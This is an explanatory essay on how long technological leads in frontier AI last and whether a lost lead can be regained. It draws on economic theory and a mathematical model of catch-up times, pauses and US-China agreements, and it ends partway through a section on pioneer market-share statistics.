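# How long technological leads last, and whether a lost lead in AI can be regained

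## What it means to hold, lose and regain a technological lead

A company or country holds a technological lead when it can do something with a technology that its rivals cannot yet do, or cannot do as well. In artificial intelligence, this usually means a lead in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Much of the argument over AI policy depends on the belief that whoever falls behind in frontier AI stays behind.

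In a 2025 TED talk, transcribed in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, the former Google chief executive imagined two rivals on the same path to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), one of them six months behind. The leader has a thousand human programmers and is building a million artificial ones, so it improves faster and faster. Speaking as the rival, Schmidt concluded, "I will not be able to catch you." *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he repeated the scenario at a Washington technology exposition and said the side left behind would have to consider bombing the leader's data centers.

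Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* summarizes a fundraising document that the news site TechCrunch obtained in 2023. In it, Anthropic predicted to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch later. In September 2026, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the industry to slow down. Two days later, President Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). He did not want to cede the American edge to China, according to the headline of PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). If nobody can regain a lost lead, any rule that slows American developers risks losing the lead permanently.

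### Three claims in one

Applied to a leader who is thinking of slowing down, the belief joins three separate claims:

1. A follower can pass the leader.
2. The former leader cannot then return.
3. The loss matters for good, because of what the new leader does with its position.

Holding, losing and regaining a lead each require their own evidence. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described OpenAI as playing catch-up to Anthropic, despite its early lead from ChatGPT. That is decent evidence that a follower can pass a leader. It leaves open whether OpenAI can regain the lead, but if anything it suggests that falling behind isn't permanent, since Anthropic was previously behind.

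Every overtaking shows that someone who is behind can take the lead. So anyone who believes that China could pass the United States, but that the United States could never pass China back, needs a reason why overtaking is possible now and impossible later. The most important candidate reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this had begun to happen across the industry and had made progress drastically faster since roughly that summer. Past overtakings cannot settle whether it would also stop followers from catching up.

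Whether losing a lead does lasting harm is a separate question, because a country could trail forever in most uses of AI and suffer little for it. In an interview with Sweet (2026) in *Who'll win AI race?*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman compared frontier models to ever faster cars. Most drivers gain nothing from a car that does 500 miles an hour instead of 100. But Furman thought the second-best model might not work in cybersecurity and espionage.

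A country could also suffer a great deal from losing the lead only briefly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks without human help. The paper argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. An equally good American model a few months later would restore parity in capability, but would not by itself remove the intruders.

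### Gap, lag and catch-up time

The frontier is the highest AI capability anyone has reached by a given date. The leader is the developer or country at the frontier, and a follower is one behind the frontier and trying to catch up.

The capability gap and the lag are two common measures of how far behind a follower is. The capability gap is the difference in performance at one moment, in units such as points on an index. The lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current performance. Anthropic writes that the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is a lag. China would then get the equivalent of America's 2028 models in 2029 or 2030.

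Gap and lag can move quite differently. Suppose that a follower reproduces each of the leader's results exactly six months later, and that each half-year brings twice as much progress as the one before. On an invented index where the leader starts at 100 points, the race looks like this:

| Months since start | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 110 | 100 | 10 points | 6 months |
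| 12 | 130 | 110 | 20 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 170 | 130 | 40 points | 6 months |
| 24 | 250 | 170 | 80 points | 6 months |

The gap in points grows eightfold while the lag in months stays the same, so the follower can seem to be either dropping out of contention or keeping pace, depending on which measure is used.

In Schmidt's scenario, a steepening curve is enough to widen the gap, but if both rivals are on the same path, the follower gets its own million artificial programmers six months later, and then its curve steepens too. For the lag to grow, the leader must have some advantage that the follower does not acquire on reaching the same level, such as more chips. Or the lag may stay at six months while the gap becomes so wide that the leader can stop the follower. Strategists call such a lead, which lets its holder dominate all rivals, a decisive strategic advantage.

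Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped improving today. Suppose the leader in the table stops at month 24 with 250 points, six months and 80 points ahead of the follower. If the follower keeps retracing the leader's path, it needs six months to catch up. If it can only repeat its latest gain of 40 points per half-year, it needs a year. If it learns enough from the leader's finished models to gain 160 points per half-year, it needs three months.

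Catch-up time is the number that matters to anyone who proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without necessarily stopping it. According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. But the usual estimates of that lead are lags. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, for instance, told a committee of Congress that the top Chinese models trail by several months or more. Catch-up time is how long China would take to cover that distance if the United States slowed down, which is harder to observe.

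An irreversible loss, finally, means falling behind with no feasible way to restore parity before the lead has had its decisive effect. For example, a follower that needs six months to catch up has lost irreversibly if the leader needs only three months to put its rivals out of action. A follower ten years behind has not lost irreversibly if it can still catch up and nothing decisive happens in those ten years. Restoring parity takes less than regaining the lead. A follower can also leapfrog the leader by moving first to a new technology, without having matched the leader in the old one.

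### How a developer makes a frontier model

The developer starts with a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The developer runs enormous amounts of text, code and other data through the network on many thousands of specialized chips, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network predicts the data well. Next, the developer has the model attempt tasks such as programming or mathematics, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to good scores. The developer then tests the model and decides whether to release it. Most leading American companies keep the weights private and sell access to their models, while many Chinese companies publish the weights, which lets others run and modify these open-weight models on their own machines.

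Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is the ingredient that a government can most easily restrict, because it depends on physical chips. Methods are harder to restrict because they spread through published papers and when researchers change employers. Better methods improve algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a given capability requires less compute. A follower can also use distillation, which is training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Diffusion is the spread of knowledge and capability from leader to follower by any route.

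People disagree about which ingredient decides the race. Anthropic puts compute first, arguing that finding better methods takes many experiments and therefore many chips. Chan accepts that scarce chips hold Chinese laboratories back, but thinks the laboratories have made real innovations in efficiency and that distillation does not fully explain their progress. If Anthropic is right, a lead in chips should produce a lasting lead in models, though it would do so less reliably on Chan's account.

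### What one can lead in

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, lists a dozen areas in which a country can lead and points out that one country need not lead in all of them. Even Schmidt, despite the scenario in which one race decides everything, wrote in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (2025) that the United States would stay ahead only if it competed on all fronts. Six kinds of lead come up repeatedly.

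When people talk about a lead in AI, most have in mind the best released model, or the public frontier, which is the easiest to check because anyone can test it. Developers may also have better unreleased models, which outsiders cannot measure. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so for a time the best model the public could use was not the best that existed. Comparisons of released models can therefore understate or overstate a lead, depending on which side is holding more back.

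A country can lead in one input to AI, such as compute, without leading in another, such as research talent. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that energy, talent and compute would decide who keeps the lead in frontier AI, and judged that China meaningfully lagged only in compute. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at leading AI conferences in 2022.

A lead in users is different from a lead in quality. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, describes two ways to win the race, which are reaching superintelligence first and having the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He reports that Qwen, a Chinese model family, was downloaded three billion times in six months. Downloads are a weak measure of dependence, however. Furman observed that people can so far switch chatbots fairly easily, so a lead in users is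 not very secure.

A country can also lead in using AI across the economy and the military, though it is often unclear who is ahead. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* found that surveys contradict one another. In one from July 2024, 83 percent of Chinese organizations said they used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones, yet the Americans were slightly ahead in fully implementing it. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* gives the United States the lead in software and China the lead in physical AI, such as robots.

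A lead in AI models could turn into military power quickly in some areas and slowly in others. Anthropic expects a government to deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Bauschard objects that drones also require minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply lines. Both can be right, because cyberattacks are mostly software and need much less physical production than drones.

### Companies and countries

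A country leads in a technology if any of its companies does, so its lead can outlast the decline of every firm that once held it. In 2026, for example, Anthropic passed OpenAI. Tech Brew's *The underdog era* put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion, against an estimated $30 to $33 billion for OpenAI. The United States' rank did not change, because both companies are American.

Companies and countries also differ in how they can regain a lead. A company that falls behind may lose its investors and close, unlike a country. But it can hire from its rivals and buy the same chips, while a country may face export controls and closed borders. Frequent changes of rank among American companies show that being first with the technology does not guarantee staying first. But those companies share suppliers, investors and a labor market, and China and the United States share much less. A national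 rule also slows all of a country's developers together, so no domestic rival can make up for the delay.

### The kinds of evidence

Critics of the race argument object more to its lack of evidence than to any particular error. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* likened Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma, and Bauschard called Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated." The same objection would apply to an unsupported claim that lost leads can always be regained.

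Economic theory can identify the conditions under which a leader pulls away or a follower narrows the gap, but not which of them hold in AI. A formal model can be used to calculate how long a leader could pause without losing its lead, but only if someone supplies the numbers. Statistics on many past innovations give a base rate, though most of those innovations were ordinary products whose makers had no prospect of dominating their rivals. Histories of countries and firms show how recoveries happened, but writers tend to pick the dramatic ones, and a handful of cases can be found to support almost any thesis.

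Evidence from AI itself is more relevant but covers a very short period. Measurements of today's gaps describe only released models and past trends. Experiments and company disclosures on copying show what followers can learn while they have access to the leader's models, but the leader may cut off that access. Data on chips cover only one of several inputs. All of this evidence comes from a time when people did most of the research, so predictions about a world in which AI does that work have to rely mostly on reasoning about how fast such systems could improve and what might slow them down.

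## Economic theory of leaders and followers

A company that enters a new market first gets some advantages over later entrants, and also takes on costs that they avoid. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, reviewed the research of the time and found three main advantages:

1. The pioneer learns from experience before anyone else does, and it may win the patents.
2. It can take scarce resources before its rivals arrive.
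3. Its customers may find it costly to switch to a later brand.

Later entrants can copy what the pioneer paid to develop and wait to see which designs and markets work. They can also enter with a newer technology while the pioneer sticks with the old one out of habit.

In UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, Lieberman concludes that being first is better only in some circumstances. The article also describes models by the management scholars Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla, in which pioneers do better when the market evolves slowly and the technology advances little. Frontier AI is close to the opposite case, with a fast-changing market and rapidly advancing technology.

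Being first into a market is different from being at the frontier, though. Microsoft bought the operating system that made it famous, and Apple didn't really invent the personal computer. The important question for AI policy is how a developer stays at the frontier, regardless of who reached it first.

### Why a lead can feed on itself

Producers get better at making something by making it, which economists call learning by doing, so whoever produces most tends to improve fastest. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, applied this idea to whole countries. In their model, one country makes all the manufactured goods and becomes more productive as its total output accumulates. The other country grows food, so it doesn't get better at manufacturing. As long as the technology stays the same, the productivity gap keeps widening.

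The model assumes that experience stays inside the country that gained it. Brezis and colleagues defend this by noting that much practical knowledge is hard to write down and passes mainly through personal contact. Some of what AI researchers know surely spreads this way, but published papers and the outputs of finished models cross borders easily, so the assumption fits AI less well than a 19th-century textile district. The model also assumes that learning slows as a technology matures.

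A technology can also become more attractive because more people use it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may choose either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else chooses it too.

Arthur's formal model has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of buyer who arrive in random order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one type values A 10 points above B, the other values B 10 points above A, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds one point to its value. At first, buyers choose their own favorites. But if A gets more than 10 adopters ahead, even buyers who prefer B get more value from A. From then on everyone chooses A, and B never recovers. Because A's lead came from the chance order in which buyers arrived, A may not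 be the better technology in the long run.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that expectations can make this stronger. Something similar could happen with AI companies. If investors and engineers believe that the current leader can never be caught, they have a reason to fund it or work for it, which makes it a little harder to catch.

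However, Arthur assumes that both technologies are open to everyone. His buyers become locked into a technology, not a company or country. If the whole world settled on one way of building AI models, American and Chinese developers could both use it. Lock-in protects a particular leader only if that leader owns the product people can't leave, such as a social network, and so far chatbot users aren't locked in that way.

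### How followers learn from leaders

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* that being behind has advantages. A country that industrializes late can adopt the most modern machinery without first paying for the earlier versions, so it can grow faster than the leader did at the same stage. But in his account of 19th-century Europe, latecomers needed new institutions to finance industrialization, such as investment banks in Germany and the state in Russia.

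Borrowing explains catching up better than it explains overtaking. A follower has less left to borrow as it nears the frontier, and to pass the leader it has to find something new or use known methods better.

Borrowing knowledge also requires expertise. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argued that a company can recognize, understand and apply outside knowledge, an ability the paper called absorptive capacity, only if it already knows a good deal about the subject. In their account, a company's research both produces new knowledge and keeps the company able to use other people's. The harder the outside knowledge is to learn, the more the company's own research matters.

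Cohen and Levinthal give one of the better theoretical arguments that a lost lead may be impossible to regain. If a company stops investing in a fast-moving field, it may never be able to use new knowledge from that field again, which they call lockout. First, it can no longer tell which new developments are important, so it sees no reason to return. Second, even if it does, it now has more to learn, and returning costs more than staying would have. Hiring experts only partly solves this, because newcomers need time to learn how the company works.

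Lockout is a much greater danger for a company that leaves the field than for one that slows down. An American developer that delayed training its next model by six months but kept its researchers at work would still understand whatever its rivals published. If it dismissed them for several years, it might not. Similarly, Chinese laboratories cut off from American models would have less to learn from, but they would keep the ability to learn as long as they did serious research of their own.

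### Why a follower may give up

A follower that could catch up might still decide that trying isn't worth the money. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies when this happens.

In their simplest model, two firms are trying to make the same discovery, and the first to succeed gets a patent. A firm's chance of success on any day depends on how long it has been working, and neither firm can work faster than the other. The patent is valuable enough to repay one firm's research, but if both firms keep going until one succeeds, both would expect to lose money. A firm that stops cannot rejoin the race.

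Suppose that firm A starts one day before firm B. B could still get lucky and make the discovery first. But B quits immediately, for the following reasons:

1. A firm's chances improve with experience, so after long enough it pays to continue even against a rival that never quits.
2. A reaches that point before B does.
3. From then on A will certainly stay. B would lose money by staying too, so B has to quit.
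4. Both firms can work this out at the start. Whatever B spent before quitting would be wasted, so B never begins.

A one-day lead thus leaves A as the only firm in the race. This result assumes that the two firms can't both expect a profit, since otherwise both would stay. It also assumes that B can never get ahead of A in experience, however lucky it is with the discovery itself.

Fudenberg and colleagues then let the follower, B, leapfrog the leader, A, by splitting the research into two stages, a preliminary invention and the development of a patentable design. Chance partly determines who makes the preliminary invention first. If B does, B becomes the favorite and A may quit. That possibility can keep B in the race, at least for a while, but with other costs and probabilities B still quits at the start.

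Secrecy can also keep the race open. In a third model, a firm can advance one research step in each period, or two steps at more than double the cost, and it doesn't see what its rival is doing until the period ends. In an invented example, the patent is worth 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 20. The leader needs one more step, and the follower needs two. If both finish in the same period, the firm with more total steps wins, and a coin toss decides a tie.

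If the leader always took the cheap single step, the follower would sprint, paying 20 to draw level and get an even chance at 100. If the leader always took two steps, the follower would quit, and the leader would be wasting money on the second step. So both have to be unpredictable. The leader takes the single step 40 percent of the time, so a sprint brings the follower 0.4 × 50 = 20 on average, which is what it costs. The follower quits 70 percent of the time, so the leader's two choices are each worth 80 on average. The follower wins 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6 percent of such races.

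If the follower is two or more steps behind, it always quits, because even a successful sprint would leave it at least one step behind, where its expected profit is zero. A larger prize doesn't change this. If firms find out about each other's work sooner, a smaller lead makes the follower quit. If they find out immediately, only firms that are exactly level compete.

AI developers keep much of their current work secret, which by this reasoning should encourage followers to stay in the race. In the model, the leader hurries when a follower might be catching up unseen, and slows to a less expensive pace once the follower has dropped out. More generally, a leader that can see what its rivals are doing has less need to hurry, because it can respond in time. This is some reason to think that good information about Chinese progress would make it safer for American developers to slow down.

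But I would not expect AI followers to behave like B.

Governments may pay for AI research that loses money, because they want the capability for national security. A patent race has a single prize, which the law reserves for the winner, but no law stops a second developer from building an equally good AI model a few months later. For an AI race to end as conclusively, the winner would have to stop its rivals some other way.

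### Why a leader may miss the next technology

Skill in an old technology can make a leader slow to adopt a new one. Brezis and colleagues show how by adding a new technology to their model of two countries. The new technology is better than the old one for people with equal experience in both, but at first, people using it do worse than experts using the old one.

Suppose that people everywhere spend two thirds of their income on manufactured goods and the rest on food. In the model, wages in the country that makes the goods then settle at twice those in the country that grows the food. The other numbers in this table are invented:

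| Country and technology | Wage | Output per worker | Labor cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, old | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Leader, new | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Follower, old | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Follower, new | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |

Firms in the leading country have no reason to switch, because the new technology would raise their costs from 0.20 to 0.33. In the follower country, the new technology brings the cost down to 0.17, below the leader's 0.20. Manufacturing becomes profitable there for the first time, so the follower adopts the technology and starts to learn. The leader's wage advantage falls at once from 2 to about 1.67, the ratio of 10 to 6.

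In this example, the old technology has little room left for improvement, while the new one can eventually reach 24 units per worker. When the follower passes 10 units, it becomes the more productive country. When it passes 20, it takes over manufacturing completely, and the former leader produces only food. The former leader is now the low-wage country, so it could use the next new technology to come back in the same way.

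In the model, firms in the leading country don't switch early, even if they know that the new technology will eventually replace the old one, because everything a firm learns spreads to all the other firms in its country. A firm that switched early would bear the cost while its competitors shared the benefit. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government might therefore do some good by paying firms to switch.

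"Leapfrogging in International Competition" gives four conditions for this kind of leapfrogging. Wages must differ a lot between the countries, the new technology must look unproductive to experienced users of the old one, experience with the old technology must not help much with the new one, and the new technology must eventually be much better. The third condition matters a great deal because if the leader's experience let it start at 12 units per worker instead of 6, it would switch immediately and probably stay ahead.

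AI does not fit these conditions well. Frontier developers are few and large, and they keep much of what they learn to themselves, so they have more reason than the firms in the model to invest early in a promising method. Their chips, data and engineers would probably be useful for the next method too. The closest parallel to the follower's low wages in the model may be China's shortage of chips, which gives its laboratories a stronger reason to try methods that need less compute. But if such a method worked, American developers could adopt it and run it on more chips, unless it was hard to copy.

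A leader may also hold back from innovating because it profits from the old technology, while a new entrant has no such income to lose. Brezis and colleagues cite work by the economist Jennifer Reinganum showing that, when research results are uncertain, an established monopolist may put less effort into innovation than its challengers. This effect seems more relevant to a company with a profitable older business than to one that sells only AI.

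### Conditions for a lasting lead

Four conditions for a lasting lead stand out, though theory can't tell us how often they hold. AI meets them to different degrees:

- **Imitation is costly.** AI meets this condition only in part. Followers can pick up methods fairly cheaply, but not a data center full of chips.
- **Learning is cumulative and stays with the leader.** Developers do use what they learned from one model to build the next, but much of that knowledge also reaches their rivals. Self-improving AI could make this condition much stronger than it was in the industries that these economists had in mind.
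- **The technology does not change in a way that makes the leader's experience useless.** Nobody can know this in advance. AI methods change quickly, but so far there is no strong reason to think that the next change would wipe out the value of the leaders' chips and skills.
- **Rivals give up.** AI clearly fails this condition at present. Anthropic kept going when it was behind OpenAI, and Chinese laboratories keep going although they trail by months. The United States would hardly give up either if China passed it, given how much importance its government attaches to winning.

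## A mathematical model of how long a leader can pause

A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combined both in one equation to work out how long a leading country could stop improving its AI before a rival caught up.

In the simplest version, the follower gains a fixed number of points, a, from its own research each month. Diffusion also closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, G, each month. The follower's total speed is a + δG points per month.

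Suppose that the follower has been keeping pace with the leader, and the leader then stops. The catch-up time T follows in a few steps:

1. As the gap shrinks, the δG part of the follower's speed shrinks with it, while a stays the same. The total speed therefore decays exponentially at the rate δ.
2. When the follower draws level, the gap is zero and only a is left. So T is the time the speed takes to fall from a + δG to a.
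3. Let u = δG/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. The speed has to fall by a factor of 1 + u, which takes T = (1/δ) ln(1 + u) months.
4. Before the halt, both countries were moving at a + δG, so the lag was G/(a + δG). Dividing T by the lag gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u.

That ratio is 1 when there is no diffusion, and it rises as diffusion becomes more important. In this version, catching up always takes at least as long as the lag, because the follower kept pace only with the help of the leader's discoveries. Once the leader stops making them, the follower has fewer and fewer left to learn from, and it has to make the last advances mostly by itself.

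Take a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12. The ratio is then 2, which requires u to be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress when the leader stops. With a starting gap of 100 points, the formula gives:

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap (points) | Own research (points a month) | Diffusion (points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
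| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower covers more than two thirds of the distance in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

### Where the six and 12 months come from

Gan took both numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group published in August 2026. The group put the American lead in raw capabilities at about four to eight months. It also estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It gave no calculation for the one-year estimate.

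The research group Epoch AI has measured the lag and found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Nobody has measured the catch-up time, because no leader has stopped. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that any estimate of it is a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

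The 80 percent figure is therefore only the value that would make the two estimates consistent, not evidence that Chinese laboratories get most of their progress from American ones. It also changes a lot when the estimates change. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a lag of four months implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress, and a lag of eight months implies 58 percent.

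### How strong is the follower?

Gan's full model adds acceleration, which the simple equation leaves out. In it, compute doubles every six months in both countries, and research gets faster as the AI models that assist it improve. Research speed also rises with the square root of compute, so a country needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed.

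Gan then chose the follower's research speed and rate of diffusion to match the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time. With these values, the follower is very weak on its own. At the same date and level of capability, it would do research at only 13 percent of the leader's speed, as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's compute.

That seems too weak for China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast. By Gan's square-root rule, a ninefold advantage would make research three times as fast. On these figures, Chinese research would run at between a third and a half of the American speed.

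Gan also calculated catch-up times for followers that do more of their own research and copy less. All of them start six months behind:

| Follower's research speed (leader = 1) | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 months |
| 1.00 | 0% | 4.4 months |

With Parrack's ratios, China's catch-up time would be roughly seven to eight and a half months. An estimate of a year could still be right if Chinese laboratories get much less research out of each chip than American ones do, but otherwise it looks too long.

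The follower in the bottom row has as much compute as the leader and catches up in less time than the lag, even though it learns nothing from the leader. It can do this because the leader made the same progress six months earlier, with half as much compute. So catching up takes longer than the lag for a follower that depends heavily on diffusion, but not for one with enough chips of its own.

A leader can lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower's research or making its own discoveries harder to copy. In Gan's calibration, cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 months to only 13.5, and halving the rate of diffusion raises it to only 14.9.

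### Slowing down instead of stopping

If the leader keeps moving at speed v, the gap settles toward (v − a)/δ, the point where the leader adds as much to it each month as the follower takes away. The follower can overtake only if v is less than a, the speed at which the follower would move without any diffusion. In the worked case with a gap of 100 points, a is about a fifth of the leader's former speed.

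However, a small lead leaves little time to react. In the same example, a leader that dropped to half speed would stay ahead indefinitely, but the gap would shrink from 100 points toward 37, and the catch-up time from 12 months toward 6.8. If the leader later had to stop completely, it could do so for only about half as long.

In the full model, a leader going at full speed puts half of its compute into capability research. Gan finds that the leader can cut this share to 0.86 percent without ever losing the lead. If it cuts the share to 0.5 percent and puts 25 percent into safety research, the follower passes it after about 20 months.

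The 0.86 percent minimum depends almost entirely on how weak the follower is. If the leader's research were only 1.9 times as fast as the follower's, as in Parrack's comparison of laboratories, the same formula would give a minimum of about 14 percent. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest capping capability research at 15 percent of a company's compute, which they estimate would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by a year. That cap would leave far more capability research than the United States needs to keep its lead over Gan's follower, but only just enough to keep it over the stronger one.

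### When both countries stop

Even if the leader has a year before others catch up, that may be much less time than safety requires. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an agreement with China.

If both countries stop improving their models, the capability gap stays fixed. But Gan assumes that they keep installing chips, so the later a follower secretly broke the agreement, the more compute it would have. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year of compliance it would need 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74. The exact numbers depend on the calibration, but under any calibration the catch-up time falls toward zero as long as the follower does some research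 of its own and its compute keeps growing.

Gan uses this to estimate how long an agreement could last. In an example with invented payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond, and 1.0 if they go back to racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 percent. Reaching that chance takes more monitoring when the catch-up time is shorter. If the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

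That happens 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement stays worthwhile through month 31.8. After that, a cheating follower could not catch up before the 36-month pause in the example is due to end. Since the payoffs and monitoring costs are invented, these dates are not forecasts of how long a real treaty would last. But inspectors who had a year to discover cheating at the start of a pause would have considerably less time later, even though the gap between the two countries' models looked the same. Their time would shrink more slowly if the agreement also limited the growth of compute.

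### When pacing makes the race more dangerous

A country can keep its lead throughout a slowdown and still end up in more danger. In Gan's scenario, a leader racing alone has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the AI Futures Project offered only as an example. If the follower races too, the chance that either causes one is 80 percent.

Gan then has the leader adopt a ceiling on monthly risk, so that it slows down whenever its AI becomes too dangerous. This lowers the leader's risk, considered alone, from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the combined risk from 80 to 97 percent. A rule that researchers may use only older AI models to develop new ones has a similar effect, raising the combined risk to 87 percent.

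Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. That gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level, and Gan assumes the follower accumulates safety knowledge only half as fast. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader spends 5 percent of its compute on capability research and 25 percent on safety throughout, the combined risk is 41 percent. A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29 percent.

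These results assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes, for example because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. If the follower instead carries on to the end, an unrestrained race has a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk ceiling leaves that at 99 percent, and the rule on older models lowers it to 97, so the claim that these rules backfire depends heavily on the assumption. The 12-month pause also looks much less effective if the follower carries on, with a risk of 94 percent.

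### Regaining the lead after a pause

Gan also considers a leader that pauses too long, stopping for 36 months while the follower continues at full speed. The follower catches up after a year and then pulls ahead. But when the old leader restarts, it still finishes first, at month 39.6.

Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to learn from and loses the diffusion that supplied most of its progress. Epoch AI similarly argues that copying innovations or training on rivals' outputs mainly helps laboratories with little compute catch up, and that only better algorithms of their own could let them overtake. Meanwhile, the old leader's compute has doubled six times, so it restarts with 64 times as much as when it stopped and does research eight times as fast. It finishes in under four months. By itself, the follower would have needed until about month 48.

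This result includes a moderate form of recursive self-improvement, in which each country's research speeds up tenfold between the start and the finish as its AI improves. Better AI helps the follower while it is ahead, but not enough to make up for its shortage of compute. In Gan's model, the old leader also learns nothing from the follower while it is behind. In reality it probably could, which would make it easier to regain the lead.

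But would the old leader still win against a stronger follower? Gan reports only the 36-month pause. Solving the same equations for other followers gives the longest pause after which the old leader still finishes first:

| Follower's research speed (leader = 1) | Follower draws level | Longest pause the leader can recover from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (Gan's calibration) | Month 12 | About 46 months |
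| 0.33 (nine-to-one compute) | Month 8 or 9 | About 29 months |
| 0.53 (3.5-to-one compute) | About month 7 | About 20 months |
| 1.00 (equal compute) | Month 4.4 | 4.4 months |

With either of Parrack's ratios, the leader could still win after a 12-month pause but not after a 36-month pause, because the follower would finish within those 36 months. Against the follower with a research speed of 0.53, a leader that paused for 12 months would fall behind around month 7 and pass the follower again around month 16. Against an equally fast follower, it could never regain the lead, because it would have no speed advantage to close the gap.

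If the race is faster, the leader can't pause for as long and still recover. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months for the stretch that takes 18 months in the model. If that stretch takes 9 months, the longest recoverable pause in the third row falls from about 20 months to about 13.

The old leader must also keep adding compute while it waits. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could spend a pause serving customers, which would help pay for new chips. If the leader's compute did not grow during the 36 months, the leader would need another 18 months to finish after restarting, and even Gan's weak follower would finish first.

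Finally, finishing first may not decide the race. In the example with a 12-month pause, the follower holds the lead for about nine months. If it could use that time to disable the leader's data centers or stop it from buying chips, the equations for the leader's return would no longer apply. Gan's analysis of agreements assumes that even a temporary lead is valuable, because a country might be able to use it before either side finishes.

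## Statistics on how long innovators stay ahead

Gan had to assume how fast a follower learns from a leader, because nobody has measured it well for AI. For older products, from safety razors to fax machines, economists and marketing researchers have worked out how often the first company in a market stayed on top and how cheaply its rivals copied it. One group has also counted how often a brand that lost first place got it back.

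### How pioneers fared

Until the early 1990s, most statistics favored pioneers, the companies that were first to sell a new kind of product. Much of the evidence came from two databases, PIMS and ASSESSOR, in which pioneers had an average market share of about 30 percent. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Golder and Tellis argued that the databases made pioneers look more successful than they were.

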